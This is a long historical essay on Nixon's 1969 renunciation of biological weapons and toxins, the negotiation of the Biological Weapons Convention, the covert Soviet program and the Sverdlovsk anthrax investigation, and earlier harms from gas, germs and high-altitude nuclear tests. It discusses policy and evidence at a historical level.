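Of the explanations for Nixon's decision, low military value has the most evidence behind it. Laird, DuBridge and Kissinger's staff all gave this reason privately, and Wheeler conceded most of the point. Kissinger recalled in January 1970 that officials had agreed, with the Joint Chiefs' endorsement, that nuclear weapons would be preferable for strategic use. The timing is less conclusive than it was for orbital bombs, which officials had judged inferior before anyone proposed a ban. Britain had been proposing a separate ban on biological weapons since 1968, so the advisers of 1969 knew that judging the weapons useless would help that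 proposal. Meselson remembered the armed services as reluctant about biological weapons, which, if he was right, suggests that their lack of interest began earlier.

There is also direct evidence that officials wanted to protect chemical weapons and tear gas. Laird's warning about the trap comes close to the document that Tucker lacked, and Nixon agreed that chemical and biological weapons should be treated separately. The first item in Kissinger's order banned the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" from official use. In December Laird wrote to other agencies that the phrase should be "stricken from our lexicon".

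The tactic only partly worked. Mauroni complains that Congress and others kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one category, which held back modernization of the chemical arsenal. According to Wright, the United States made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987. The hope of saving chemical weapons probably explains the form and timing of Nixon's announcement better than the decision itself. Once Wheeler had given way, nobody at the meeting was arguing for keeping biological weapons, so Nixon did not need anything in return for giving them up.

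Nixon did expect the decision to bring good publicity. He told the meeting that public relations were very important, and asked for a statement showing the right leadership with national security in mind. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about". A president can enjoy the credit for something he would have done anyway, but Nixon's pleasure in it makes the decision harder to describe as a reluctant concession to critics.

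The evidence that arms talks with Moscow motivated the decision is weaker than one might expect. Negotiations on limiting nuclear missiles had opened in Helsinki the day before the meeting, yet in the minutes Nixon mentions them only as an example of how to brief Congress. Officials were thinking more about agreements on chemical and biological weapons. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty without a settled position. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents says that the renunciation was meant to lead to Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol and to a convention on biological weapons. The Senate approved neither during Nixon's first term.

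In public Nixon gave a different reason. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This was partly DuBridge's argument about unreliability, presented as a danger to mankind. Nixon may also have believed it. Meselson says that he gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, and that Kissinger passed it to the president and later reported that it had made a big impression. The story is weak evidence, but fear of an epidemic and doubts about military value both supported giving up the weapons.

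### Toxins and where to draw the line

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, and officials disagreed about whether he had renounced them. At the end of December Kissinger ordered a second study. His committee met on 29 January 1970, and the minutes show how hard it can be to turn a general promise into a rule.

Kissinger began by asking what a toxin was and how it differed from nerve gas. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, answered that toxins were scientifically chemicals because, unlike germs, they do not multiply in the body. But the known military toxins came from biological processes, and some had effects that most people would call disease. Someone who classified weapons by their effects or by how they were made could therefore count a toxin as a biological weapon.

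The group then considered whether toxins were worth having. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that a given amount of toxin could cover a larger area than the same amount of other chemicals, though toxins did not last as long. Kissinger reasoned that because the United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first, it would use toxins only against an enemy that had already used such weapons, and that enemy would have masks. Masks gave good protection against toxins, while some nerve agents could pass through the skin. McRae agreed that toxins were a poor choice for retaliation. Vannoy replied that the United States knew too little about toxins to rule them out, and that they might prove to be the best weapon it had.

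The discussion produced three options. Kissinger later sent them to Nixon with the views of each agency.

| Option | What the United States could still do | Who favored it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Develop, store and retaliate with any toxin | Joint Chiefs | Biological production of toxins would make the November promise look false |
| II | Do the same, but only with toxins made by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and the deputy secretary of defense | The finished product would be identical however a country had made it |
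| III | Keep defensive research only | State Department, arms control agency and US Information Agency | Critics might ask why other chemical weapons should be exempt |

McRae gave the strongest argument against the first option. Making toxins biologically would build up the country's ability to make germ weapons, and so bring biological production back "by the back door". A factory that could make toxins could also make germ weapons, and an outside observer would have to rely on the owner to say which it was making.

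The second option seemed to solve this by closing the biological plants. It relied on a distinction that a chemist could defend, and it allowed research in a new field. But no country had yet synthesised a toxin of military interest, and doing so would take at least three to five years. Frank Shakespeare, head of the US Information Agency, asked what would stop a country from making toxins biologically and claiming that they were synthetic. Kissinger replied that the United States could shut its own biological facilities. This would make it harder for the United States to cheat, but it would not help anyone verify the claims of a rival that had kept such plants.

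Even the third option, the widest ban, was hard to verify. Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell a defensive research program from a full one. Vannoy said it could not without fairly full inspection. McRae thought outsiders might be able to see that equipment such as spray tanks was missing. The ban therefore made research only slightly easier for outsiders to check, but it removed every legal excuse for making toxins in military quantities.

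Kissinger nevertheless recommended the second option. He doubted that toxins would ever be very useful, but he did not want to close off research before anyone knew for certain. He also worried that if the president renounced one chemical that a factory could synthesise, people would ask why he did not renounce them all. Laird had raised the same concern in November, and it was now an argument against a wider ban.

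Nixon chose the third option. His initials appear on Kissinger's memo beneath the words "Option III", which are in an unidentified hand. The White House announced the decision on 14 February, and the formal order followed on 20 February. It limited work on toxins to defensive research, whether they were produced biologically or by chemical synthesis.

In January Meselson had written a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", and he says Kissinger told him that its section on the president's authority and credibility was all that mattered to Nixon, who made the decision in Florida. In that section Meselson repeated a question from a *Washington Post* editorial. As he remembers it, the question was how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon had in fact renounced only the first use of nerve gas, so the question as Meselson recalls it was inaccurate, but the White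 House could expect questions of that kind.

The story comes secondhand, and Meselson has an obvious interest in it, but other records make it plausible. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists both his paper and a *Post* editorial from 9 January. Shakespeare had warned the committee that continuing to make toxins would weaken the effect of the November announcement, and the State Department and the arms control agency had said much the same. The decision is the clearest case in these records of outside pressure changing the result, since Nixon rejected the advice of both Kissinger and the Pentagon. The military also gave up little. It had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk, and its toxin bullets were obsolete. The most promising toxin it gave up was enterotoxin, the only one the Joint Chiefs had thought worth developing.

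In July 1970 Laird planned to halve the biological research budget, then about $20 million a year, and the Pine Bluff plant went to the health department the next year. This made renunciation harder to reverse than Kissinger's staff had supposed in October 1969. However, a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax and other agents that should have been destroyed, and apparently shellfish toxin too. Because the rule was simple, the breach was easy to recognise once discovered, but that took five years.

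### Useless to its owner, dangerous in other hands

Wheeler had offered the low cost of biological weapons as a reason to keep them, but Meselson thought it was the best reason to get rid of them. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, likewise argued at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969 that the spread of such weapons would reduce the value of America's nuclear and conventional lead. Wright quotes an observer who had said in 1964 that great powers benefit from keeping war "very expensive".

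This argument about a "poor man's atomic bomb" seems at first to contradict the advisers' other conclusion, that germs were too slow and unreliable to be worth keeping. Weapons with those flaws would seem to pose little threat in the hands of a poorer state.

Both judgments can be true, because a weapon's value depends on what else its owner has and what the owner wants to do. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which worked faster than germs, and had promised not to use lethal agents first. A state without nuclear weapons lacks that alternative, and one that plans to strike first may not mind waiting for people to fall ill. The delay could also help a saboteur escape. Kissinger's committee recognised part of this when it agreed that biological weapons were useful mainly for offence. The New York subway trials are more alarming as a sign of what a small group might do than as preparation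 for a war with the Soviet Union.

Some of the defects would trouble any owner, though. An epidemic could spread back to the attacker, and a small state would know even less than Fort Detrick about how many people an attack would infect. The argument is therefore strongest for a government or group willing to accept great uncertainty, and weaker as a claim that biological weapons would give dozens of countries a dependable substitute for a nuclear arsenal.

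It is also uncertain how much the argument influenced Nixon. Wright calls it "possibly decisive", and Meselson says he put it to Kissinger in private papers. But nobody raises it in the minutes of 18 November, and Kissinger did not include it among the arguments on biological weapons that he sent the president. The nearest thing in the White House papers is a warning from February 1970, when Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson and Gerard Smith, head of the arms control agency, said that American interest in toxins might encourage other countries. Fred Iklé, who ran the same agency later in Nixon's presidency, made a forward-looking argument to senators after the decision, saying that without a ban, advances in biology could cause suspicion.

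To keep a cheap weapon out of other countries' hands, the United States also needed those countries to give it up. Closing Pine Bluff removed one example for them to copy, but it did not stop them from building their own plants. Publicity might even make the weapons more attractive to them, which is why Meselson preferred to circulate his papers privately and avoided writing articles about how terrible the weapons were. Nixon, however, had now told the world that they could cause global epidemics.

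## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet program that broke it

The United States bound only itself when it closed the plant at Pine Bluff. To bind other countries, it backed a treaty that Britain had already drafted. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 while secretly starting the largest biological weapons program in history.

### From the British draft to signature

Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented Britain's draft treaty on biological weapons in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to the CBW Events chronology. Diplomats had usually treated biological and chemical weapons as one problem until then, but Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, they argued that the Geneva Protocol had covered both, and that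 a treaty on biological weapons alone might speed up the chemical arms race. Their concern about chemical weapons was reasonable, since Melvin Laird, the US defense secretary, wanted to renounce biological weapons partly to keep America's chemical ones.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation reversed its position and submitted a draft that banned only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin, a White House aide, reported this to Henry Kissinger the same day. In his memorandum, he recalled an earlier hint from the Soviet ambassador that Moscow might change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. He thought Moscow now assumed ratification would come soon. Guhin was only guessing at Soviet motives, but if Moscow did act in return for ratification, it acted four years before the United States ratified the protocol in 1975.

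The United States agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text. That text did not ban the use of biological weapons, but American officials decided that a line in the preamble would be enough. They pushed much harder against clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol already prohibited tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. As in the Antarctic negotiations, they fought hardest over things their country was using or planned to use.

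The two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August. Britain refused to sponsor the text, according to a headline from the next day listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, and soon proposed changes. Britain's own draft had provided for the UN Secretary-General to investigate automatically if a state complained of a biological attack. According to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, a member of Parliament asked the government in November to try to restore this provision, but the final text sends complaints to the Security Council. The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov.

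### Why the convention has no inspectors

Kissinger wrote in 1971, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. This contradicts a summary by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, which says that the superpowers deleted it from the British draft. Britain had argued since 1968 that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons. The superpowers did drop a provision for investigations, but these would have begun only after an alleged attack, so they would not have found a hidden factory.

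Kissinger told Nixon that inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Inspectors would have to enter vaccine plants, drug companies and military laboratories, because a fermenter full of anthrax looks much like one full of something harmless. Every American agency therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

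A system isn't adequate just because no better one is attainable. But the agencies also assumed that the weapons had little use. The United States had already renounced them, so it gave up nothing more by accepting a treaty without inspectors, and it would benefit from any country that complied. A government that still had to decide whether to disarm would probably have asked for more verification.

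The Soviet government had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, though it had made an exception for its Antarctic stations, where it had little to lose. Satellites had partly made up for the lack of inspectors in the case of orbital weapons, but they could not show what a laboratory was growing. By the time the superpowers agreed on a text, a few people in Moscow also had a new program to hide.

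### A program that had nearly died

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) is the fullest short account of that program. The evidence on the program is much poorer than the evidence on Nixon's decision, because Russia keeps the documents secret and the officers who ran the program have spoken of it only to deny it. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in its civilian branch, who lacked the clearance to know why the leadership wanted the weapons.

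The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, and had turned nine agents into weapons, including plague and smallpox. But by the late 1960s the work had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later joined the program, said the military command considered ending it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Lee DuBridge told Kissinger much the same about the American program. Soviet biology was also backward, because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev both trusted, had kept proper genetics out of it until 1964.

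In Zilinskas's account, two men rescued the program: Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist. Ovchinnikov saw that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the new techniques were vital to national defense, modeling his letter on one from 1938 in which a physicist had urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Several colleagues said that Ovchinnikov cared little about germ warfare and wanted money and influence. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

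A top secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian drug industry but reported to the army. Its Ferment project developed weapons against people, and its Ekology project developed weapons against animals and crops. The expanded program turned 15 agents into weapons, four of them for use against livestock. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order, according to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

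Some of the research went well beyond anything Fort Detrick had tried. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 900-page book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes efforts to combine genes from different viruses and to disguise germs so that standard tests would miss them. In a project called Hunter, scientists tried to put a virus inside a bacterium, so that treating the bacterial infection with antibiotics would release the virus. The program never completed a system for delivering germ bomblets by SS-18 missile. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design, apparently because in the 1970s the United States had declassified many papers on its old program.

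The Soviet Union was a party to the convention from the day it took effect in 1975, so its biological weapons program was illegal from then on.

### How investigators traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials attributed the deaths to contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies blamed Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. When the agencies later reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and a visit by the Soviet defense minister, according to the National Security Archive.

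Some American allies and independent scientists thought this evidence was thin. Matthew Meselson, who had argued against the American program, took the Soviet explanation seriously. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of which they attributed to eating infected meat. Meselson and several colleagues thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence. He was finally able to take a team to the city in June 1992.

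*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the cases without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. The team checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends about where the victims had been. They identified 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

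They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

Five army reservists among the victims made it possible to date the release to Monday 2 April. They lived and worked in other parts of the city, but had attended classes that began that day at a base next to Compound 19. The first person fell ill on 4 April, and airport weather records show that in that period the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports for the rest of the month. Bad meat would not have sickened people along the path of one day's wind, and the autopsies indicated that the victims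 had inhaled the spores.

Later work on preserved tissue is consistent with this. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* matched the bacteria to a broad family that fits reports about the strain. According to those reports, it was Anthrax 836, a weapons strain that Soviet scientists had isolated from a rodent in the 1950s.

Meselson's team established where the spores came from and when, but not what they were for. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. Because the convention bans germs according to their purpose, 66 deaths downwind of a military laboratory did not prove a violation, and proving one required an account from someone inside the program.

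### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Hoffman dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas dates it to March. Pasechnik described a huge network that was engineering new germs, and the British quietly told the Americans.

Papers kept by a Central Committee official show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, replied that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. This counts against the claim, which a Soviet negotiator had made to Meselson, that the ministry could restrain secret weapons programs. In 1990 it could not secure even limited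 disclosure about an accident, and in 1971 very few officials had the clearance to know that the program existed.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a history of the program. Hoffman considers it so selective that it misled Gorbachev too. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

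Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported in June that he had acknowledged that military researchers working on a germ weapon caused the epidemic. He also admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in breach of the convention, and ordered it to stop. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the program, described it in *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman.

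In September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British experts into the military's biological institutes, but the army never opened them. After Vladimir Putin came to power the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and it has since maintained that all the Soviet work was defensive.

### Why Moscow did it

One explanation for the Soviet violation is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. The KGB told scientists in the program that the Americans were still making germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. When the Soviet health minister toured former American facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet theory was that Washington had closed its army laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which was very similar to what Moscow was doing with Biopreparat.

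American intelligence encouraged this belief through Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who was secretly working for the Americans. He passed Moscow false reports of a hidden American program. Raymond Garthoff, who had helped to negotiate the 1963 ban on orbital weapons, described the operation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake".

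It was a mistake, but probably not the main cause. Garthoff found a reference to a Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American program, which still existed then. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services had good enough sources to know that the program had ended. Ovchinnikov's case also rested on what genetic engineering might make possible later, which a visit to an empty laboratory could not have settled.

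Other explanations involve Soviet war plans. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the target. Others expected the Soviet Union to use the weapons after a nuclear exchange with the United States. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to attack the survivors with waves of plague. But these scientists were repeating what military colleagues had told them, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine what the weapons were for.

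Fear of an American arsenal does not explain very well why Moscow built a secret one, though, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The bureaucratic explanation fits better. Ovchinnikov wanted funds for biology, and Smirnov wanted to save his directorate. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to a defense ministry with plenty of money. Nobody with the power to stop the program had a strong reason to, and everyone involved expected it to stay hidden.

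This history also fits what sceptics of arms control would predict. The Soviet armed forces lost interest in biological weapons when they seemed useless, and the government broke its promise once new technology made them look worth having.

### Whether the ban disarmed one side

Critics of the convention can point out that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, just as the Soviet Union was expanding its program. American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, and the convention provided no other way to learn about it. The ban may also have made cheating more valuable. Zilinskas argues that Moscow wanted weapons its enemies did not know about and so could not defend against, and a treaty that encouraged other countries to relax their defenses would have helped.

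Defenders reply that the United States had lost nothing it needed. It could still answer any attack with nuclear weapons, and General Wheeler had not argued very hard for keeping biological ones. Keeping them would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, since in 1967 Moscow gave the American program as a reason for its own. The United States lacked warning, and vaccines and drugs that worked against engineered strains, and a few hundred pounds of anthrax and toxins in Arkansas would not have supplied them. Nixon's order allowed defensive research to continue, so the country could have prepared better without breaking any promise.

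The defenders have the stronger argument about the American weapons. But the critics are right that the convention did not protect its members from a determined cheat, and a country that had given up a weapon it needed would have been in serious danger.

Defenders also say that few states have sought biological weapons since 1972. Jonathan Tucker thought many more would have done so without the American example. Iraq is the best-known exception besides the Soviet Union, and *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) studies the two together to see how violations might be detected. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the convention caused. Governments that never signed anything could have read the same assessments as Nixon and concluded that biological weapons were slow and unreliable. The count of states with programs may also be too low, since it omitted the Soviet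 program, the largest of all, for nearly twenty years.

### The protocol of 2001 and the convention now

Once the Soviet violation was public, other countries tried to add a way to check compliance with the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025), who followed the talks as outside experts, recount that a special conference in September 1994 agreed to negotiate a protocol. By 2001 negotiators had a draft that would have required states to declare their main laboratories and accept visits to them. On 25 July that year the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. The Bush administration held that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose American defense work and commercial secrets. Kissinger had objected to inspection on much the same grounds thirty years earlier.

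The first objection has some force, since NTI notes that any country with a developed drug industry could make biological weapons, and inspectors would have many places to look. But the visits of January 1991 suggest that inspections can be useful even when they don't directly uncover a violation. The Soviet hosts were still concealing the program, yet the visitors could tell that something was wrong. Dando and Whitby think the parties have wasted the two decades since the protocol failed.

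The convention has 189 parties but only a tiny secretariat in Geneva, which the 2022 review conference expanded from three posts to four. The same conference set up a working group on compliance, verification and scientific developments, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told it that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to track scientific developments. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports his warning that AI is making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture, which the Soviet Union's Ekology project was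 working on in the 1970s.

Some governments hope AI can also help check compliance. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software could plausibly search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of hidden work faster than a staff of four. It could not get inspectors into the Russian military institutes, and it would struggle, as a human inspector would, to tell what a batch of germs is for.

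### Could there have been a verified treaty in 1972?

Kissinger's memo says that a complaints procedure was the only attainable system, but it mentions no attempt to find out whether Moscow would accept more. It is also unclear whether Washington would have accepted more. To judge that, historians would need to know whether any American agency designed an inspection scheme and, if so, how the army and the drug companies responded.

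The Soviet papers matter most. The instructions behind the reversal of 30 March 1971 might show whether the leadership discussed inspection, and whether it would have accepted some in exchange for American ratification of the Geneva Protocol. It also matters whether Brezhnev approved the new weapons program before he approved the draft treaty. If he did, he was planning to cheat, and no treaty with real inspections was possible. If he approved the treaty first, there may have been room to bargain over inspections.

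Russia's conduct after 1992 is discouraging, because the army kept inspectors out even when the president had promised to let them in. By then, however, the army had two decades of illegal work to conceal. In the late 1960s its program was stagnant, and some of its own commanders wanted to close it. A record of the General Staff's debate over closing the program would be the most useful document. If those commanders came close to winning, an offer of mutual inspection in 1969 or 1970 would have reached Moscow when it had much less to hide.

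## How far the dangers had already been experienced

The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but it happened seven years after states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so it cannot have frightened them into signing. Earlier events may have done so. By 1972 governments had seen the use of poison gas, radioactive fallout, the deaths of sheep near a nerve agent testing site in Utah, and the Cuban missile crisis. If those events persuaded states to act, the three agreements are weaker evidence that states can act on a danger they have only imagined.

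People could have experienced the dangers in four ways before an agreement was reached. They may have suffered from the weapon itself or from a related weapon. A test may have gone wrong or an accident occurred, or a disaster may have been narrowly avoided.

| | Antarctica | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the weapon itself | None | None | Japanese attacks in China |
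| Harm from a related weapon | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Poison gas in the First World War |
| Test or accident that went wrong | Fallout from tests elsewhere | Starfish Prime, 1962 | Nerve gas at Dugway, 1968, and on Okinawa, 1969 |
| Near miss | Shots at Hope Bay, 1952 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | None publicly known |

An event can have caused a decision only if it happened first and the decision-makers knew about it. Several of these events happened after the decision or were unknown to the decision-makers at the time.

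### Japan's attacks in China

During its war in China, the Japanese army bred plague and other germs at Unit 731, a secret establishment near Harbin, and killed prisoners there in experiments. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infested fleas on Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941, and plague broke out in both cities. Estimates of the total dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* lists such fleas, along with cholera, anthrax and glanders, among the weapons that aggressor states used or field-tested in the past century. On all but the lowest estimates, biological weapons had already caused mass harm.

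In a secret paper prepared for a November 1969 meeting, Nixon's advisers in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that, as far as anyone knew, biological agents had "never been employed in modern times". In the same passage they listed Japan's use of poison gas in China. A few months earlier, the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) had found "no clear evidence" that anyone had used germs as a modern military weapon. This was the unanimous view of fourteen experts, including a Soviet chemist and a Japanese bacteriologist.

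In 1949 a Soviet court at Khabarovsk convicted twelve Japanese of preparing and using biological weapons. Western governments mostly dismissed the trial as propaganda. American officers had promised the leading Japanese scientists immunity in return for their data, which gave Washington a reason not to discuss the subject.

The American paper was top secret, so it was not meant to mislead the public and probably reflects what officials believed. The attacks in China had already caused harm, but the officials who gave up biological weapons thought they were dealing with something new, so those attacks cannot have done much to persuade them.

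### Poison gas and the Geneva Protocol

People remembered gas much more than germ warfare. United Nations experts estimated that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 100,000 deaths. Public outrage led states to sign the Geneva Protocol in 1925, and at Poland's suggestion they extended it from gas to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Hardly anyone had used germs as a weapon by then, and states banned their use because gas had horrified them.

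In 1899 governments also signed a declaration at The Hague condemning shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had fired them in quantity. The declaration did not prevent gas warfare. In the first big attack, in 1915, the Germans killed 5,000 people with gas released from cylinders, which the declaration did not mention.

The ban that followed the war lasted better. Experience of gas had made states readier to promise restraint, but they did not always keep the promise. In Europe, the armies of the Second World War had large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The experts thought the Protocol might have helped to deter them, but those armies also knew that the other side could reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, all against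 enemies who could not easily retaliate.

The experts had no battlefield record for biological weapons, so they relied on field trials and natural epidemics. People knew what an epidemic could do, which made the danger easier to picture than that of a bomb in orbit. But natural outbreaks could not show how well a weapon would work, and the experts concluded that the effects of an attack might be devastating or negligible.

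### Fallout and the ban on explosions in Antarctica

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Public fear of fallout grew for the rest of the decade. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Congress held long hearings in 1957 on the spread of radioactive cesium and strontium, and scientists from the US Weather Bureau warned that rain and snow could carry both to the ground. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, published the same year, people in Australia wait for the fallout from a northern war to drift south and kill them.

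Fear of fallout passes both tests as a cause of the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions, because it came before the ban and the Argentine and Australian delegates gave it as their reason in 1959. Moore was right about the influence of the anti-nuclear movement. The delegates only had to suppose that a bomb in Antarctica would do the same harm that bombs had already done elsewhere.

The ban on military bases in Antarctica was more speculative. Nobody had built a missile base there, and the nearest thing to a warning was the shooting at Hope Bay, which was about who owned the land. Negotiators did foresee the danger of such bases, but the superpowers had no known plans to build them, so banning them required little sacrifice.

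### Starfish Prime

On the night of 9 July 1962, crowds in Hawaii gathered on rooftops and beaches to watch the United States explode a 1.4-megaton bomb 248 miles above the Pacific. The sky turned lime green, then pink, then deep red. Buono reports that on Oahu, about 900 miles from the launch site, hundreds of streetlamps went out, telephones failed, and burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off. Communications between the United States and Australia stopped for twenty minutes.

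The worst damage took longer to appear. A nuclear explosion at that height releases vast numbers of electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in a belt around the planet. Satellites crossing the belt lose power as the radiation wears out their solar cells. Starfish Prime damaged at least six satellites, including the American communications satellite Telstar, the Soviet Kosmos 5 and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1. Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, reported that Ariel 1's solar paddles were badly damaged but that the satellite had not failed completely.

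American scientists knew that the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from a nuclear explosion. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted this in 1957, hoping that a belt of radiation could destroy incoming missiles. The United States secretly exploded three small nuclear bombs in space in 1958 to test the idea. When the *New York Times* revealed those tests the next year, the astronomer Bernard Lovell expressed dismay that anyone would interfere with the Earth's surroundings before scientists had investigated them. In April 1962, as a new series of tests began, 3,000 people protested in Tokyo, and police arrested more than 300 at the American embassy in London.

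The warnings did not stop Starfish Prime, but the damage it caused had more effect. Soviet cosmonauts condemned the test, as did newspapers from Egypt to India, and more than 700 British scientists asked governments to discuss such experiments openly beforehand. Within a month Kennedy told officials to postpone any test that might endanger the next American astronaut, Wally Schirra, and to see which others they could drop. He also remarked that there was little use in warning the Russians about electrons and then adding more. Smaller high-altitude explosions still went ahead that autumn, but in August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

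Starfish Prime therefore helps explain the test ban, but it explains the ban on orbital weapons much less well. Canada had proposed that ban in the spring of 1962, and Kennedy had set up his committee on space negotiations on 26 May, six weeks before the explosion. In July he questioned the need for inspection, so the test may have been on his mind. But the officials whose arguments Buono reports were worried about inspection, spy satellites and Soviet intentions, not radiation.

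The test showed that one explosion could disable satellites without hitting them. The damage made scientists want to protect space, but some officers wanted to be able to cause it, and the Air Force used the results to win approval for a new anti-satellite weapon, Program 437.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy approved the proposal to ban orbital weapons on 2 October 1962, two weeks before he learned that there were Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The crisis that followed brought the superpowers close to war for thirteen days, but it cannot have prompted Washington to seek the ban.

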